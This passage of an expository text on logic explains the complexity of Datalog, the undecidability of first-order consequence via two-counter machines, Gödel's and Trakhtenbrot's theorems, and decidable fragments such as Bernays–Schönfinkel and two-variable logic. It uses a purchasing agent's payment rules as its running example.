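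An "or" among a rule's conditions is harmless. Straß observes in *Horn Logics and Datalog* that a rule that looks disjunctive can still be Horn. For example, (unlisted ∨ unsigned) → forbidden is shorthand for two definite clauses, unlisted → forbidden and unsigned → forbidden.

### Datalog

So far every invoice and supplier has needed its own atoms and its own copies of the rules. Datalog adds variables and constants to definite clauses but no function symbols, which would let the rules generate endless new objects and make consequence undecidable. In Datalog the company can write one rule for all invoices, and it can let managers delegate their authority:

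- manager(x) → authorised(x)
- (authorised(x) ∧ delegates(x, y)) → authorised(y)
- (signs(x, i) ∧ authorised(x)) → approved(i)

A rule holds for every way of replacing its variables with constants. The middle rule is recursive because *authorised* is both a condition and the conclusion, so it covers chains of delegation of any length. Suppose the records contain manager(ana), delegates(ana, ben), delegates(ben, cleo) and signs(cleo, inv7). The procedure derives that Ana is authorised, then Ben, then Cleo, and finally that invoice 7 is approved.

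Datalog is decidable because a program can ground it (replace its variables with constants in every possible way) and then apply the propositional procedure. With the four constants here, the first rule has 4 ground instances because it has one variable, and the other two rules have 4² = 16 each because they have two, for a total of 36. Only four of these contribute anything. One of the useless instances, for example, is about invoice 7 delegating its authority to Ana.

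A rule with v variables has cᵛ instances when there are c constants. With 1,000 constants, the three delegation rules have 2,001,000 instances, which a computer can handle easily, but a single rule with six variables would have 10¹⁸ instances.

There are therefore two answers to the question of how hard Datalog is. Data complexity measures the cost as the facts grow while the rules stay fixed. The number of variables is then fixed too, so the number of ground instances is polynomial and the problem is in P. Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, shows that it is P-complete with a program of only two rules:

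- fact(x) → true(x)
- (rule(x, y, z) ∧ true(y) ∧ true(z)) → true(x)

The database can store any propositional knowledge base, with an entry rule(x, y, z) for each clause (y ∧ z) → x. These two rules derive true(x) exactly when x follows from the stored clauses, so Datalog with fixed rules is at least as hard as the propositional problem.

In combined complexity, the rules can grow as well, and Datalog is EXPTIME-complete. The proof again simulates a computer, but it numbers the steps in binary. Ordering the one-digit numbers takes three facts: 0 is first, 1 is last, and 1 follows 0. Each further digit needs five rules, including one that handles carrying, as when 0111 becomes 1000. Three facts and 95 rules are therefore enough to order all 1,048,576 binary numbers of 20 digits. Because a short Datalog program can simulate a computer for exponentially many steps, no polynomial-time algorithm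 can answer all such queries.

A company is unlikely to write rules like these. Comparing two 20-digit numbers takes a predicate with 40 argument places, and Krötzsch notes that the hardness result depends on the number of argument places being unlimited. Most purchasing policies have short rules and many records, so data complexity is usually the better guide. If the rules come from someone else, though, a verifier might reasonably accept only those with a limited number of variables per rule.

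Allowing "or" in conclusions would raise both the combined and the data complexity. *Complexities of Horn Description Logics* (Krötzsch, Rudolph and Hitzler) reports that disjunction raises Datalog's combined complexity from EXPTIME to NEXPTIME and its data complexity from P to NP or coNP, depending on how one phrases the question. The increase in data complexity would be worse in practice, because running time could then grow exponentially with the size of the company's records, even for a fixed policy.

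Practical systems avoid grounding everything in advance. Forward chaining starts from the facts and fills in variables only where recorded or derived facts match a rule's conditions. Backward chaining starts from the query, so it looks only at relevant rules, but it may never stop. To show that Dan is authorised, it looks for someone authorised who delegated to Dan, then for someone authorised who delegated to that person, and so on. Straß gives an example in which such a search produces longer and longer lists of goals. The question is still decidable, and forward chaining would answer it, so the endless search is a fault of backward chaining. To avoid it, a program must detect repeated goals or use a different strategy.

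### No approval on record

The company wants a rule that forbids large payments without an approval on record, so that nobody has to enter *unsigned* by hand. Definite clauses can't express this rule, because its condition is that an approval is missing.

Under the closed-world assumption, an atom is false if it doesn't follow from the knowledge base. For definite clauses, this singles out the least model. With disjunctive facts, the assumption can lead to a contradiction. For example, neither *p* nor *q* follows from *p* ∨ *q*, so the assumption would make both false, which contradicts *p* ∨ *q*.

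New facts can only add consequences to a definite-clause knowledge base, unless we also make the closed-world assumption. Under that assumption, a late signature can cancel the conclusion that a payment is forbidden. An auditor who wants to reproduce an old decision therefore needs the records as they were when it was made.

The assumption is reasonable only for predicates whose records are complete. If a signature is missing from the database, the rule above wrongly blocks a payment, which is annoying but reversible. If a fraud report is missing, a rule that permits payment to any supplier without one lets the agent pay a fraudster. The company should also not apply the assumption to the agent's own actions. The two original rules have no clause that concludes *pay*, so the assumption would make *pay* false for every invoice, as if the commitments prohibited all payments.

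With "not" for the absence of a derivation, the new rule is:

- (large(i) ∧ not approved(i)) → forbidden(i)

The order of evaluation now matters. If a program tried this rule before following the whole chain from Ana to Cleo, it would find no approval for invoice 7 and forbid a payment that Cleo had properly approved. Stratified negation prevents this by sorting the predicates into layers and having the program finish each layer before it starts the next. A rule may use predicates from its conclusion's layer or below, but may negate only those from lower layers.

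Here *authorised* and *approved* belong to the lower layer and *forbidden* to the upper one. Suppose invoices 7 and 8 are both large, Cleo signed invoice 7, and Dan, who has no authority, signed invoice 8. The lower layer yields only authorised(ana), authorised(ben), authorised(cleo) and approved(inv7). So approved(inv8) counts as false in the upper layer, and forbidden(inv8) follows.

Some sets of rules cannot be layered this way. Suppose an invoice is escalated when it is not settled, and settled when it is not escalated. Each predicate would then have to be in a layer below the other. Either atom could be true and the other false, and the rules give no reason to prefer one choice. Such rules need another account of negation, such as those in logics for defaults.

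Stratified negation doesn't raise the complexity class. Pichler reports that evaluation remains P-complete in the facts and EXPTIME-complete overall. The evaluator runs the bottom-up procedure once per layer.

### Comparing rules over all possible facts

These results all concern one set of facts at a time. Before deployment, a verifier may want to know whether a new policy is contained in the old one, meaning that, whatever the facts, the new policy never approves an invoice the old one would refuse. There are infinitely many possible sets of facts, so the verifier can't try them all.

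A single test can sometimes show that a new policy still approves everything the old one did. Suppose that under the old policy only managers could approve payments: (signs(x, i) ∧ manager(x)) → approved(i). To compare the delegation policy with it, the verifier invents a person p and an invoice n, enters signs(p, n) and manager(p) as the only facts, and runs the new rules, deriving authorised(p) and then approved(n). This covers every case because whenever the old rule applies, the same two facts hold for some real person and invoice, and a Datalog derivation still works when its constants are replaced with others. Krötzsch proves this property for Datalog in general. If the old policy had several non-recursive rules, the verifier would run one such test for each.

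Containment fails in the opposite direction because the new policy approves invoices signed by someone to whom a manager has delegated authority. If it had held, the verifier would have had to consider signatures by managers, their delegates, the delegates of those delegates, and so on without end to prove it. A recursive policy may unfold into infinitely many cases, while a non-recursive one unfolds into a finite list, though that list may be exponentially longer than the policy.

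Chaudhuri and Vardi proved that it is decidable whether a recursive Datalog program is contained in a nonrecursive union of conjunctive queries. A conjunctive query is a single pattern of facts, such as a signature by a manager, and a union of conjunctive queries is a finite list of alternative patterns. Each derivation from the program is a tree. There are infinitely many of these trees, but a finite automaton can recognise them, and another can recognise those that contain one of the patterns. The verifier compares the two automata. The problem is complete for double exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, so the method suits small policies or policies that happen to be easy.

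When both programs are recursive, no algorithm can decide containment. Shmueli proved this, and *Equivalence of Datalog Queries is Undecidable* (1993) extends the result to whether two programs always give the same answers. Translating grammars into Datalog shows why. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings, such as "an A can consist of a B followed by a C". In Datalog this rule becomes (b(x, y) ∧ c(y, z)) → a(x, z), where b(x, y) means that the part of the string from x to y is a B. If the facts spell out a string letter by letter, the program derives that the whole string is an A exactly when the grammar generates it. An algorithm for Datalog containment could therefore decide whether one grammar generates every string that another does, which has long been known to be undecidable.

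Containment is undecidable for Datalog in general but decidable for some recursive policies. *Decidable Containment of Recursive Queries* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and Vardi, 2005) lists monadic Datalog among the decidable cases. In monadic Datalog, every predicate that the rules derive has only one argument. The delegation policy is monadic because *authorised* applies to one person and *approved* to one invoice, so a verifier could decide whether it is contained in another monadic policy. A policy that also derived who is whose indirect superior would not be monadic, because it would need a predicate with two arguments.

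In the 1990s, Levy and Rousset applied these results to verifying knowledge bases made of Horn rules. In their approach, the verifier states which inputs are valid and which outputs are acceptable, then tests whether valid inputs always lead to acceptable outputs. Suppose the company's records system guarantees that no manager is suspended and that nobody delegates to a suspended person. The company wants to be sure that no suspended person is ever authorised to approve payments. The verifier tests whether every set of facts that would lead to such an authorisation includes a suspended manager or a delegation to a suspended person, both of which the records system rules out.

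This is containment of a recursive program in a union of two conjunctive queries, so it is decidable. In this case the answer is also clear directly, because a person can become authorised only by being a manager or by receiving a delegation. Only the last step of the delegation chain matters, however long the chain is.

Levy and Rousset considered three kinds of constraint. For constraints that exclude certain combinations of inputs and outputs, and for those that require outputs to depend on inputs in a certain way, they determined when verification is decidable and its computational complexity. For constraints that require the inputs to be complete in some respect, verification is undecidable in general, but they identified two decidable cases. The results also depend on whether the rules are recursive, compare values with symbols such as <, or contain negation in their conditions.

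Even without recursion, adding rules that use negation, such as "no approval on record", can make it impossible to decide in general whether a policy could ever approve a bad invoice. Non-recursive Datalog with stratified negation can express any first-order database query whose answers depend only on the recorded data, and Pichler cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given first-order query has an answer in some database. Judging today's invoices, however, becomes hardly any harder with such rules.

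A verifier can still search for counterexamples by generating all sets of facts with one constant, then two, then three, and running both policies on each. If the new policy ever approves something that the old one refuses, the search eventually finds such a case. Otherwise the search never ends, and finding no counterexample with up to five constants doesn't rule out one with six. The company can also run both policies on each invoice as it arrives and hold the payment if they disagree. This takes polynomial time per invoice for fixed policies, but it finds a mistake in the rules only when an invoice arrives on which the policies disagree.

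## Why can no algorithm decide consequence in first-order logic?

Datalog rules can refer only to objects that the rules and records already name. Suppose the company wants its approval rule to require that some manager has signed a large payment, without saying which manager. First-order logic can express this, because it has the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"):

- ∀i ((pay(i) ∧ large(i)) → ∃m (manager(m) ∧ signs(m, i)))

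First-order logic also has function symbols, which build names for objects out of other names. An interpretation now consists of a set of objects (the domain), an object for each constant, a relation for each predicate and a function for each function symbol. The definition of consequence stays the same, but the domain may be infinite and there are infinitely many interpretations, so a verifier can't list them all in a table.

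### Every consequence has a proof

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic nevertheless has a sound and complete proof procedure. His completeness theorem guarantees a finite derivation of g from a knowledge base whenever g is true in every model of that knowledge base. An argument that goes back to Thoralf Skolem and Jacques Herbrand shows why the theorem holds by reducing first-order consequence to propositional refutation.

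Suppose the records contain pay(inv7) and large(inv7), and an auditor wants to know whether it follows that some manager has signed something. The verifier adds the negation of this query. It then removes ∃ from the approval rule by introducing a function symbol, *signer*, for whichever manager signed the invoice:

- (pay(i) ∧ large(i)) → manager(signer(i))
- (pay(i) ∧ large(i)) → signs(signer(i), i)
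- ¬manager(m) ∨ ¬signs(m, i) (the negated query)

This doesn't affect whether the sentences have a model, since in any model of the original rule, we can define *signer* to return a suitable manager for each invoice. The verifier now replaces the variables with terms, as in Datalog. But there are infinitely many terms, such as inv7, signer(inv7) and signer(signer(inv7)), so it works in stages. Stage n uses only terms with at most n nested function symbols, which gives a finite set of propositional clauses for a SAT solver. In the example, stage 1 is enough, because with inv7 for i and signer(inv7) for m, the two facts, the two rules and the negated query contradict each other.

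If g is a consequence, some stage must produce a contradiction, and the verifier will find it. To see why, suppose no stage produces one, so every stage has a propositional model. List all the atoms in some order. Give the first atom a truth value that it has in the models of infinitely many stages, then do the same for the second atom using only those stages, and so on. Each clause contains finitely many atoms and belongs to every stage from some point on, so the resulting assignment makes it true. Taking the terms themselves as the domain turns this assignment into a model of the knowledge base in which g is false, so g is not a consequence. Sentences with an equals sign need some extra axioms and a small adjustment.

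Consequence in first-order logic is therefore semi-decidable. To show that it is undecidable, we need only find one kind of knowledge base for which a decision procedure would solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

### A machine with two counters

The standard example of an unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Suppose some algorithm solved it. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses the algorithm to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would loop. D would then halt on its own text exactly when it doesn't halt on it, which is impossible.

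The halting problem remains unsolvable for very simple machines. A two-counter machine stores two natural numbers and has a finite list of numbered instructions of three kinds. The first kind adds 1 to a counter and goes to another instruction. The second tests a counter and goes to one instruction if the counter is zero; otherwise, it subtracts 1 and goes to another. The third halts. Minsky (1961) showed in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* that such machines can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given a suitable encoding of the input.

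He encoded the whole state of a Turing machine's tape as one number. If the tape spells out the number k in binary and the machine is reading square x, the first counter holds 2ᵏ · 3 to the power 2ˣ. With 101 on the tape (k = 5) and x = 2, that is 32 × 81 = 2,592. Moving to the next square doubles the number of 3s in the factorisation, so the counter becomes 32 × 6,561 = 209,952. The program does this by replacing each factor 3 with a 5, and then each 5 with 3 × 3. The second counter is scratch space. To multiply by 5, for example, the program repeatedly takes 1 from the first counter and adds 5 to the second, then moves the total back. This is very slow, but it doesn't change whether the computation ends.

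### Rules that simulate the machine

A few definite clauses can describe a two-counter machine. Let 0 stand for zero and s(x) for the number after x, so that s(s(0)) is 2. The atom conf(q, x, y) means that the machine reaches instruction q with x and y in its counters. The following machine moves the contents of the first counter to the second and then halts:

- conf(q1, s(s(0)), 0) (the start, with 2 and 0 in the counters)
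- conf(q1, s(x), y) → conf(q2, x, y) (subtract 1 from the first counter)
- conf(q2, x, y) → conf(q1, x, s(y)) (add 1 to the second)
- conf(q1, 0, y) → conf(q3, 0, y) (the first counter is empty)
- conf(q3, x, y) → halted

The bottom-up procedure from the previous section reproduces the run:

| Step | Atom derived |
|---|---|
| start | conf(q1, s(s(0)), 0) |
| 1 | conf(q2, s(0), 0) |
| 2 | conf(q1, s(0), s(0)) |
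| 3 | conf(q2, 0, s(0)) |
| 4 | conf(q1, 0, s(s(0))) |
| 5 | conf(q3, 0, s(s(0))) |
| 6 | halted |

Any two-counter machine translates in the same way, with one clause for each addition and two for each test. *Halted* is then a consequence of the clauses exactly when the machine halts.

If the machine halts, each step of its run is one application of a clause, so the procedure derives *halted*, and by soundness *halted* is a consequence. If the machine never halts, there is a model in which *halted* is false. Its domain is the natural numbers, with s as "add 1" and the instructions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and conf is true of exactly the configurations the machine reaches. Every clause is true, because each leads from a configuration the machine reaches to the next one, and the last kind of clause never applies.

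An algorithm that decided consequence would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So consequence is undecidable for definite clauses with function symbols, and also for full first-order logic, because definite clauses are first-order sentences.

Rules of this form are fairly ordinary. Suppose q1, q2 and q3 are stages of a purchasing workflow and the counters are the units on order and in stock. The clauses then specify how each stage changes the two quantities, and the query is whether the order ever closes. Undecidability arises because the quantities have no upper limit.

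Banning function symbols would not make consequence in full first-order logic decidable, because the sentence ∀x ∃y next(x, y), which gives every number a successor, can replace the function symbol s. A company uses the same pattern when it writes "every escalation goes to a further reviewer."

### How little is enough

For Datalog, fixing the rules and letting only the facts grow reduced the running time to polynomial. With function symbols, fixing the rules doesn't even make the problem decidable. A universal two-counter machine can simulate every other two-counter machine if its counters start with the right numbers. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) uses one that Ivanov, Pelz and Verlan constructed. Its program gives a fixed set of rules for which no algorithm can decide, for every choice of the one starting fact, whether *halted* follows.

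Fixing the starting fact doesn't make consequence decidable either. *Verifiable UML Artifact-Centric Business Process Models (Extended Version)* (2014) gives a reason. A program that starts with 3 and 5 behaves like one that starts with zeros and first adds 1 eight times. So halting is undecidable even for machines that always start from zero.

*Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* (Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues) states that consequence for definite clauses with function symbols is complete for the semi-decidable problems, so it is as hard as any of them. It also reports Marcinkowski and Pacholski's 1992 result that consequence is undecidable even for knowledge bases with one recursive rule and a list of facts without variables. The equivalent question of whether one definite clause implies another is also undecidable. A verifier therefore has no general method for checking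 that a single amended rule is no stricter than the rule it replaces.

The same expressive power makes definite clauses usable as a programming language. In 1978, Andréka and Németi proved in *The generalised completeness of Horn predicate-logic as a programming language* that a finite set of such clauses can define any computable function on terms without extra function symbols. They credit Robert Hill with the case of 0 and successor. If a company can write any program in its policy language, some questions about its policies will have no general algorithm.

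### Church and Turing

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"), which is to find a procedure that decides whether a first-order formula is true in every interpretation. Such a procedure would also decide consequence from a finite knowledge base, because g follows from sentences A₁, …, Aₙ exactly when (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → g is true in every interpretation. According to *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020), Hilbert clearly seems to have expected a positive solution.

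Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide consequence in first-order logic. Their proofs required a precise definition of an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* describes how Church used the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions, and the new theory of recursive functions. He first showed that the decision problem is unsolvable for logical systems that contain a certain amount of arithmetic. *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) then extended the result to Hilbert and Ackermann's first-order logic, which has no arithmetical axioms.

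Turing's proof is closer to the one above. For each of his machines, he wrote a formula that is provable exactly when the machine at some point prints a 0. Paul Bernays pointed out formal errors in the first version, and the correction to Turing (1936), *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, explains one of them. At each step, the formula had to carry over the contents of the squares the machine left unchanged, which required a proof that those squares were different from the one it changed. The original axioms were too weak for that, so Turing added a relation meaning "x precedes y". The counter-machine proof avoids this difficulty because it has no squares to carry over and its clauses never require a proof that two numbers differ.

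All these proofs show that no Turing machine decides consequence. The conclusion that no algorithm does also depends on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The thesis has no mathematical proof because it links an informal idea to a formal definition, but every general definition of computation proposed since has been equivalent to Turing machines or weaker.

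### How long should a verifier wait?

Suppose the third clause above sent the machine back to q2 instead of q1. The procedure would derive conf(q2, s(0), 0), then conf(q2, s(0), s(0)), then conf(q2, s(0), s(s(0))), and never stop. A person can see that *halted* will never appear, and a program could look for loops of this kind. But no program can recognise every case in which the query doesn't follow. If one could, the verifier could run it alongside the proof search, and one of the two would always give an answer.

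The verifier also can't calculate how long it must search before it can safely answer "no". Suppose an algorithm could compute, from the knowledge base and the query, an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, if one exists. The verifier could then check every derivation up to that length and answer "no" if none proved the query. This would decide consequence, which no algorithm can do. So as inputs get longer, the length of the longest proof needed must grow faster than any computable function of input length. A timeout, whether an hour or a year, only limits how much computation the verifier uses, and the query may still follow if the timeout expires before a proof is found.

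As with SAT solvers, a timeout shouldn't count as permission to pay. The company can ensure this by letting the agent pay only once the verifier has proved *permitted*. This will sometimes delay a legitimate payment, but as long as the company's rules for *permitted* are right, a timeout can't lead to a bad one.

Consistency is on the wrong side of this asymmetry. If the commitments are inconsistent, a search for a contradiction eventually finds one. If they are consistent, the search may go on forever. The verifier can look for a model at the same time, by trying all interpretations with one object, then two, then three. This often works well, but some consistent knowledge bases have only infinite models. Consider a company in which everyone is a manager, with these rules about who approves expenses:

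- ∀x ∃y above(y, x) (everyone has a superior to approve their expenses)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z ((above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z)) → above(x, z)) (a superior's superior is also a superior)
- ∀x ¬above(x, x) (nobody is their own superior)

The rules are consistent because the natural numbers are a model of them, with *above* read as "greater than". But no finite company can follow them. If there are finitely many managers, a chain from Ana to one of her superiors, then to one of theirs, and so on, must return to someone it has already passed. By the second rule, that person is their own superior, which the rules forbid. A search for a contradiction or for a finite model would therefore never stop, and an auditor who found the infinite model would certify a policy that nobody can keep.

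### Finite models do not help

Consequence remains undecidable even if the verifier counts only finite interpretations. This restriction is reasonable because companies are finite, and it correctly makes the three rules inconsistent. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm decides whether a first-order sentence has a finite model. The same theorem limited the comparison of Datalog policies with negation. The usual proof uses a sentence whose models correspond to the runs of a machine and whose finite models correspond to the runs that halt.

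The counter machine can supply such a sentence if each configuration also carries a time. The function s gives way to a relation, *next*, because a finite domain needs a last number. The rule for adding 1 to the second counter becomes:

- (conf(t, q2, x, y) ∧ next(t, u) ∧ next(y, z)) → conf(u, q1, x, z)

Further sentences require that whenever the machine is at an instruction other than halt, there is a next time, and a next number if the instruction adds 1. Others require that each time comes before the next one, that "before" is transitive, and that no time comes before itself. If the machine halts, the numbers up to some limit are enough to record the whole run, so the sentences have a finite model. If it never halts, every model contains an endless sequence of different times, so none is finite. An algorithm that could decide whether sentences have a finite model would therefore solve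 the halting problem.

Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, checked a proof of the theorem by computer. They started from the Post correspondence problem instead of machines because it is easier to formalise. Given a set of tiles, each with one string on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top and the bottom. Checking a given row is easy, but a solution can be arbitrarily long. They also showed that a single relation between two objects, such as *above*, is enough to make satisfiability in finite models undecidable.

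Restricting attention to finite models removes the verifier's one guarantee. By trying larger and larger domains, a program can eventually find a finite model of the knowledge base in which g fails, if one exists. If another program could confirm every case in which g holds in all finite models, the two together would decide the question, contradicting Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Truth in all finite models is therefore not even semi-decidable, so no sound proof procedure can derive every sentence that is true in all of them.

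| Does g hold in … | Can a program confirm every "yes"? | Can a program confirm every "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| every model of the knowledge base? | yes | no |
| every finite model of the knowledge base? | no | yes |
| one given finite interpretation? | yes | yes |

A database answers the question in the last row. To check ∀x ∃y above(y, x) against a personnel file, a program takes each person in turn and looks for a superior. With n objects and k nested quantifiers, this takes at most about nᵏ checks. The undecidability results don't prevent a company from checking its complete current records against any first-order rule, because they concern what holds for all the records it might ever have.

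Consequence also becomes decidable if the number of objects has a fixed upper limit, because only finitely many interpretations remain. A relation such as *above* among ten people can still take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, but a SAT solver doesn't have to list them all, and a limit of ten or twenty objects is often manageable.

### Numbers with a fixed meaning

In the counter-machine clauses, 0 and s could mean different things in different interpretations. In a budget rule, numbers and addition have their usual meaning, and the question is whether a sentence is true of those numbers. This can be easier to decide than consequence in general, because the meanings are fixed and the language may be limited.

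Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition and order is decidable. His method, quantifier elimination, replaces a formula that begins with ∃x by an equivalent one without x. Suppose the agent needs n pens, a box of 12 costs €50, and the budget is b euros. The agent can meet the need if ∃x (12x ≥ n ∧ 50x ≤ b), where x is the number of boxes. If it could buy fractions of a box, this would be equivalent to 50n ≤ 12b. For whole boxes, the formula is true exactly when 50(n + r) ≤ 12b, where r is the number from 0 to 11 that makes n + r divisible by 12. With n = 100 and b = 420, the budget would be enough if the agent could buy fractions of a box (5,000 ≤ 5,040), but it is not enough for whole boxes (5,400 > 5,040). Eliminating the quantifiers one after another leaves a statement about known numbers, which a program can check. However, Fischer and Rabin proved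 in 1974 that every decision procedure for this theory takes at least doubly exponential time on some sentences.

Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is also decidable. For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c. Adding multiplication to the theory of the whole numbers, however, makes it undecidable, because a single number can then encode an entire run of a machine. The real numbers include the whole numbers, but no formula in Tarski's language defines them, so his theory can't express statements about the number of steps in a computation.

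Consequence stays decidable when the purchasing agent's rules multiply a quantity by a known price, since 50x only abbreviates a sum. If price and quantity are both unknown whole numbers, rules about their products can express polynomial equations. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Treating prices and quantities as real numbers makes consequence decidable again, but the answers may involve fractions of a box.

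### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms, including induction, for whole numbers with addition and multiplication. It is undecidable. It is also incomplete, meaning that some sentences in its language can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Gödel proved its incompleteness in 1931, before anyone had precisely defined an algorithm, but it also follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

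The double search for g and ¬g from the first section decides any consistent, complete theory whose axioms a program can recognise. The claim that a particular two-counter machine halts can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If the machine halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that sentence by working through the run. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves no false sentence of this kind and no false negation of one. If it were complete, it would also prove, for each machine that never halts, that the machine never halts, and searching for proofs would solve the halting problem. So some machine never halts, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it doesn't. Gödel's proof constructs a specific undecided sentence, and a later refinement by Rosser assumes only that the theory is consistent.

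Adding the missing sentence as an axiom doesn't fix this, because the argument applies again to the enlarged theory. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is complete, but no program can recognise a set of axioms for it. The next table shows that decidability and completeness can also come apart in the other direction:

| Theory | Decidable? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| the purchasing rules in propositional logic | yes | no |
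| whole numbers with addition and order | yes | yes |
| real numbers with addition, multiplication and order | yes | yes |
| Peano arithmetic | no | no |
| all true sentences about whole numbers with addition and multiplication | no | yes |

Gödel's completeness theorem is about a proof procedure and his incompleteness theorem is about a set of axioms, so they don't conflict. If a machine runs forever but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, the completeness theorem implies that the axioms have a model in which the machine halts. That model contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number, and the machine halts there after one of those extra numbers of steps. The sentence saying that the machine runs forever is therefore true of the ordinary whole numbers but not in every model of the axioms. This means it isn't a consequence of the axioms, so completeness doesn't require the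 proof procedure to derive it.

Most commitments mix numbers with the company's own predicates, and adding such predicates to a decidable theory can make it undecidable. Suppose the company adds to Presburger's language a predicate flagged(n), read as "invoice number n is under review", without fixing which numbers it is true of. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) shows that satisfiability is then undecidable, even if the rules use only "for every" and such predicates have only one argument. The proof again encodes a two-counter machine, as a pattern of true and false values along the number line.

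## Which richer parts of first-order logic remain decidable?

The rules that simulate machines in the previous section create an endless supply of objects and compare several of them at once. Logicians have found decidable fragments by limiting one or the other. *On the Limits of Decision* (Bednarczyk, Kojelis and Pratt-Hartmann, 2023) sorts most of the known fragments into three families, which restrict the order of the quantifiers, the number of variables, or the objects that a quantifier may range over.

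Two rules for the purchasing agent's company will show the differences:

- ∀p (large(p) → ∃m (manager(m) ∧ signs(m, p))) (the approval rule: every large payment has a manager's signature)
- ∀m ∀p ∀s ¬(signs(m, p) ∧ paidTo(p, s) ∧ owns(m, s)) (the conflict rule: nobody signs a payment to a supplier they own)

The approval rule can demand new objects, and the conflict rule compares three objects at once.

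Several of these fragments have the finite model property, which means that every sentence with a model has a finite one. This makes consistency decidable, because searching for a contradiction and a finite model in parallel always ends. The computation needed depends on how large the smallest model can be.

### Bernays–Schönfinkel: few objects

A Bernays–Schönfinkel sentence has the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ φ, where φ contains no quantifiers or function symbols. Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel proved in 1928 that satisfiability is decidable for these sentences, and Frank Ramsey extended the result to sentences with equality. Verification researchers call this fragment "effectively propositional logic", or EPR.

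This fragment is decidable because the size of the models the verifier must check is bounded. Replacing each existentially quantified variable with a new constant leaves only universal sentences, and deleting objects from a model can't make a universal sentence false. The verifier can therefore delete every object that no constant names, so a satisfiable sentence has a model with at most as many objects as it has constants and existential quantifiers (or one object, if it has neither).

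Suppose the knowledge base contains the conflict rule, the facts paidTo(inv7, acme) and owns(ana, acme), and ∃m (manager(m) ∧ signs(m, inv7)). It has three constants and one existential quantifier, so four objects are enough. *manager* then gives 4 atoms and each of the three binary relations gives 16, for a total of 52. The conflict rule has 4³ = 64 instances. A SAT solver can immediately determine, for example, that Ana did not sign invoice 7.

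Satisfiability is nevertheless NEXPTIME-complete. A predicate with n arguments can hold or fail for each of the nⁿ combinations of n objects, so even a model with few objects may take exponential space to write down. If the number of variables per sentence has a fixed limit, there are only polynomially many instances and the problem is in NP.

The fragment can express the conflict rule but not the approval rule. Suppose some Bernays–Schönfinkel sentence were equivalent to the approval rule. Take a company with more large payments than the sentence has constants and existential quantifiers combined, each payment signed by a different manager. At least one of these managers is not among the objects assigned to the constants and existential quantifiers. Deleting that manager leaves the sentence true but leaves a large payment without a signature, which violates the approval rule.

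A company can often get around this by dividing the objects into sorts, such as payments and managers. Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017), in *Paxos Made EPR*, draw an arrow from sort A to sort B whenever a rule says that for every A there is a B. If the arrows form no cycle, only finitely many objects are needed. The approval rule has an arrow from payments to managers. If there are 40 named payments and 5 named managers, the rule adds at most 40 more managers, so 85 objects are enough. This extended fragment can express both of the company's rules, but it excludes "every reviewer has a further reviewer", because the arrow for that rule leads from reviewers back to reviewers.

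### Two variables: pairs of objects

The two-variable fragment, FO², allows quantifiers in any order but only the variables x and y. A sentence may use a variable again once its first use is over. For example, "the agent pays only suppliers endorsed by someone who reports to a director" is:

- ∀x (paid(x) → ∃y (endorses(y, x) ∧ ∃x (reports(y, x) ∧ director(x))))

The second ∃x introduces the director, and by then the sentence no longer needs the supplier.

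Dana Scott proved in 1962 that the two-variable fragment (FO²) without equality is decidable, and Michael Mortimer extended the result to FO² with equality in 1975. Later work showed that every satisfiable FO² sentence has a model of at most exponential size, which puts satisfiability in NEXPTIME. The problem is also complete for that class. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus trace this history in *The Triguarded Fragment* (2026).

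The bound comes from counting kinds of object. Ten one-place predicates distinguish only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds, so a very large model contains many objects of the same kind, and a smaller model needs only a few copies of each. These copies must be paired so that no pair has to meet incompatible requirements. For example, if Ana needs someone to report to and Ben needs someone he has never dealt with, they cannot fill these roles for each other. The proof avoids such conflicts by dividing the copies into three groups. Objects in the first group have their requirements met by objects in the second, the second by the third, and the third by the first, so no pair is used twice. Every other pair is given the same relations as some pair of the same two kinds in the original model. Objects that are the only one of their kind need separate treatment.

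This construction gets each pair right but can produce any pattern among three objects, and FO² can't express the conflict rule. It also can't require two different signatures on a payment, because that rule involves three objects, the payment and two people. Pratt-Hartmann's *Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with (Binary-Coded) Counting Quantifiers* shows that satisfiability stays in NEXPTIME when FO² is extended with counting quantifiers such as "at least two". But the extended logic lacks the finite model property, so the verifier must choose whether to check for any model or for a finite one. Both problems are decidable, and checking for a finite model is the right choice for a company.

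### The guarded fragment: objects that share a fact

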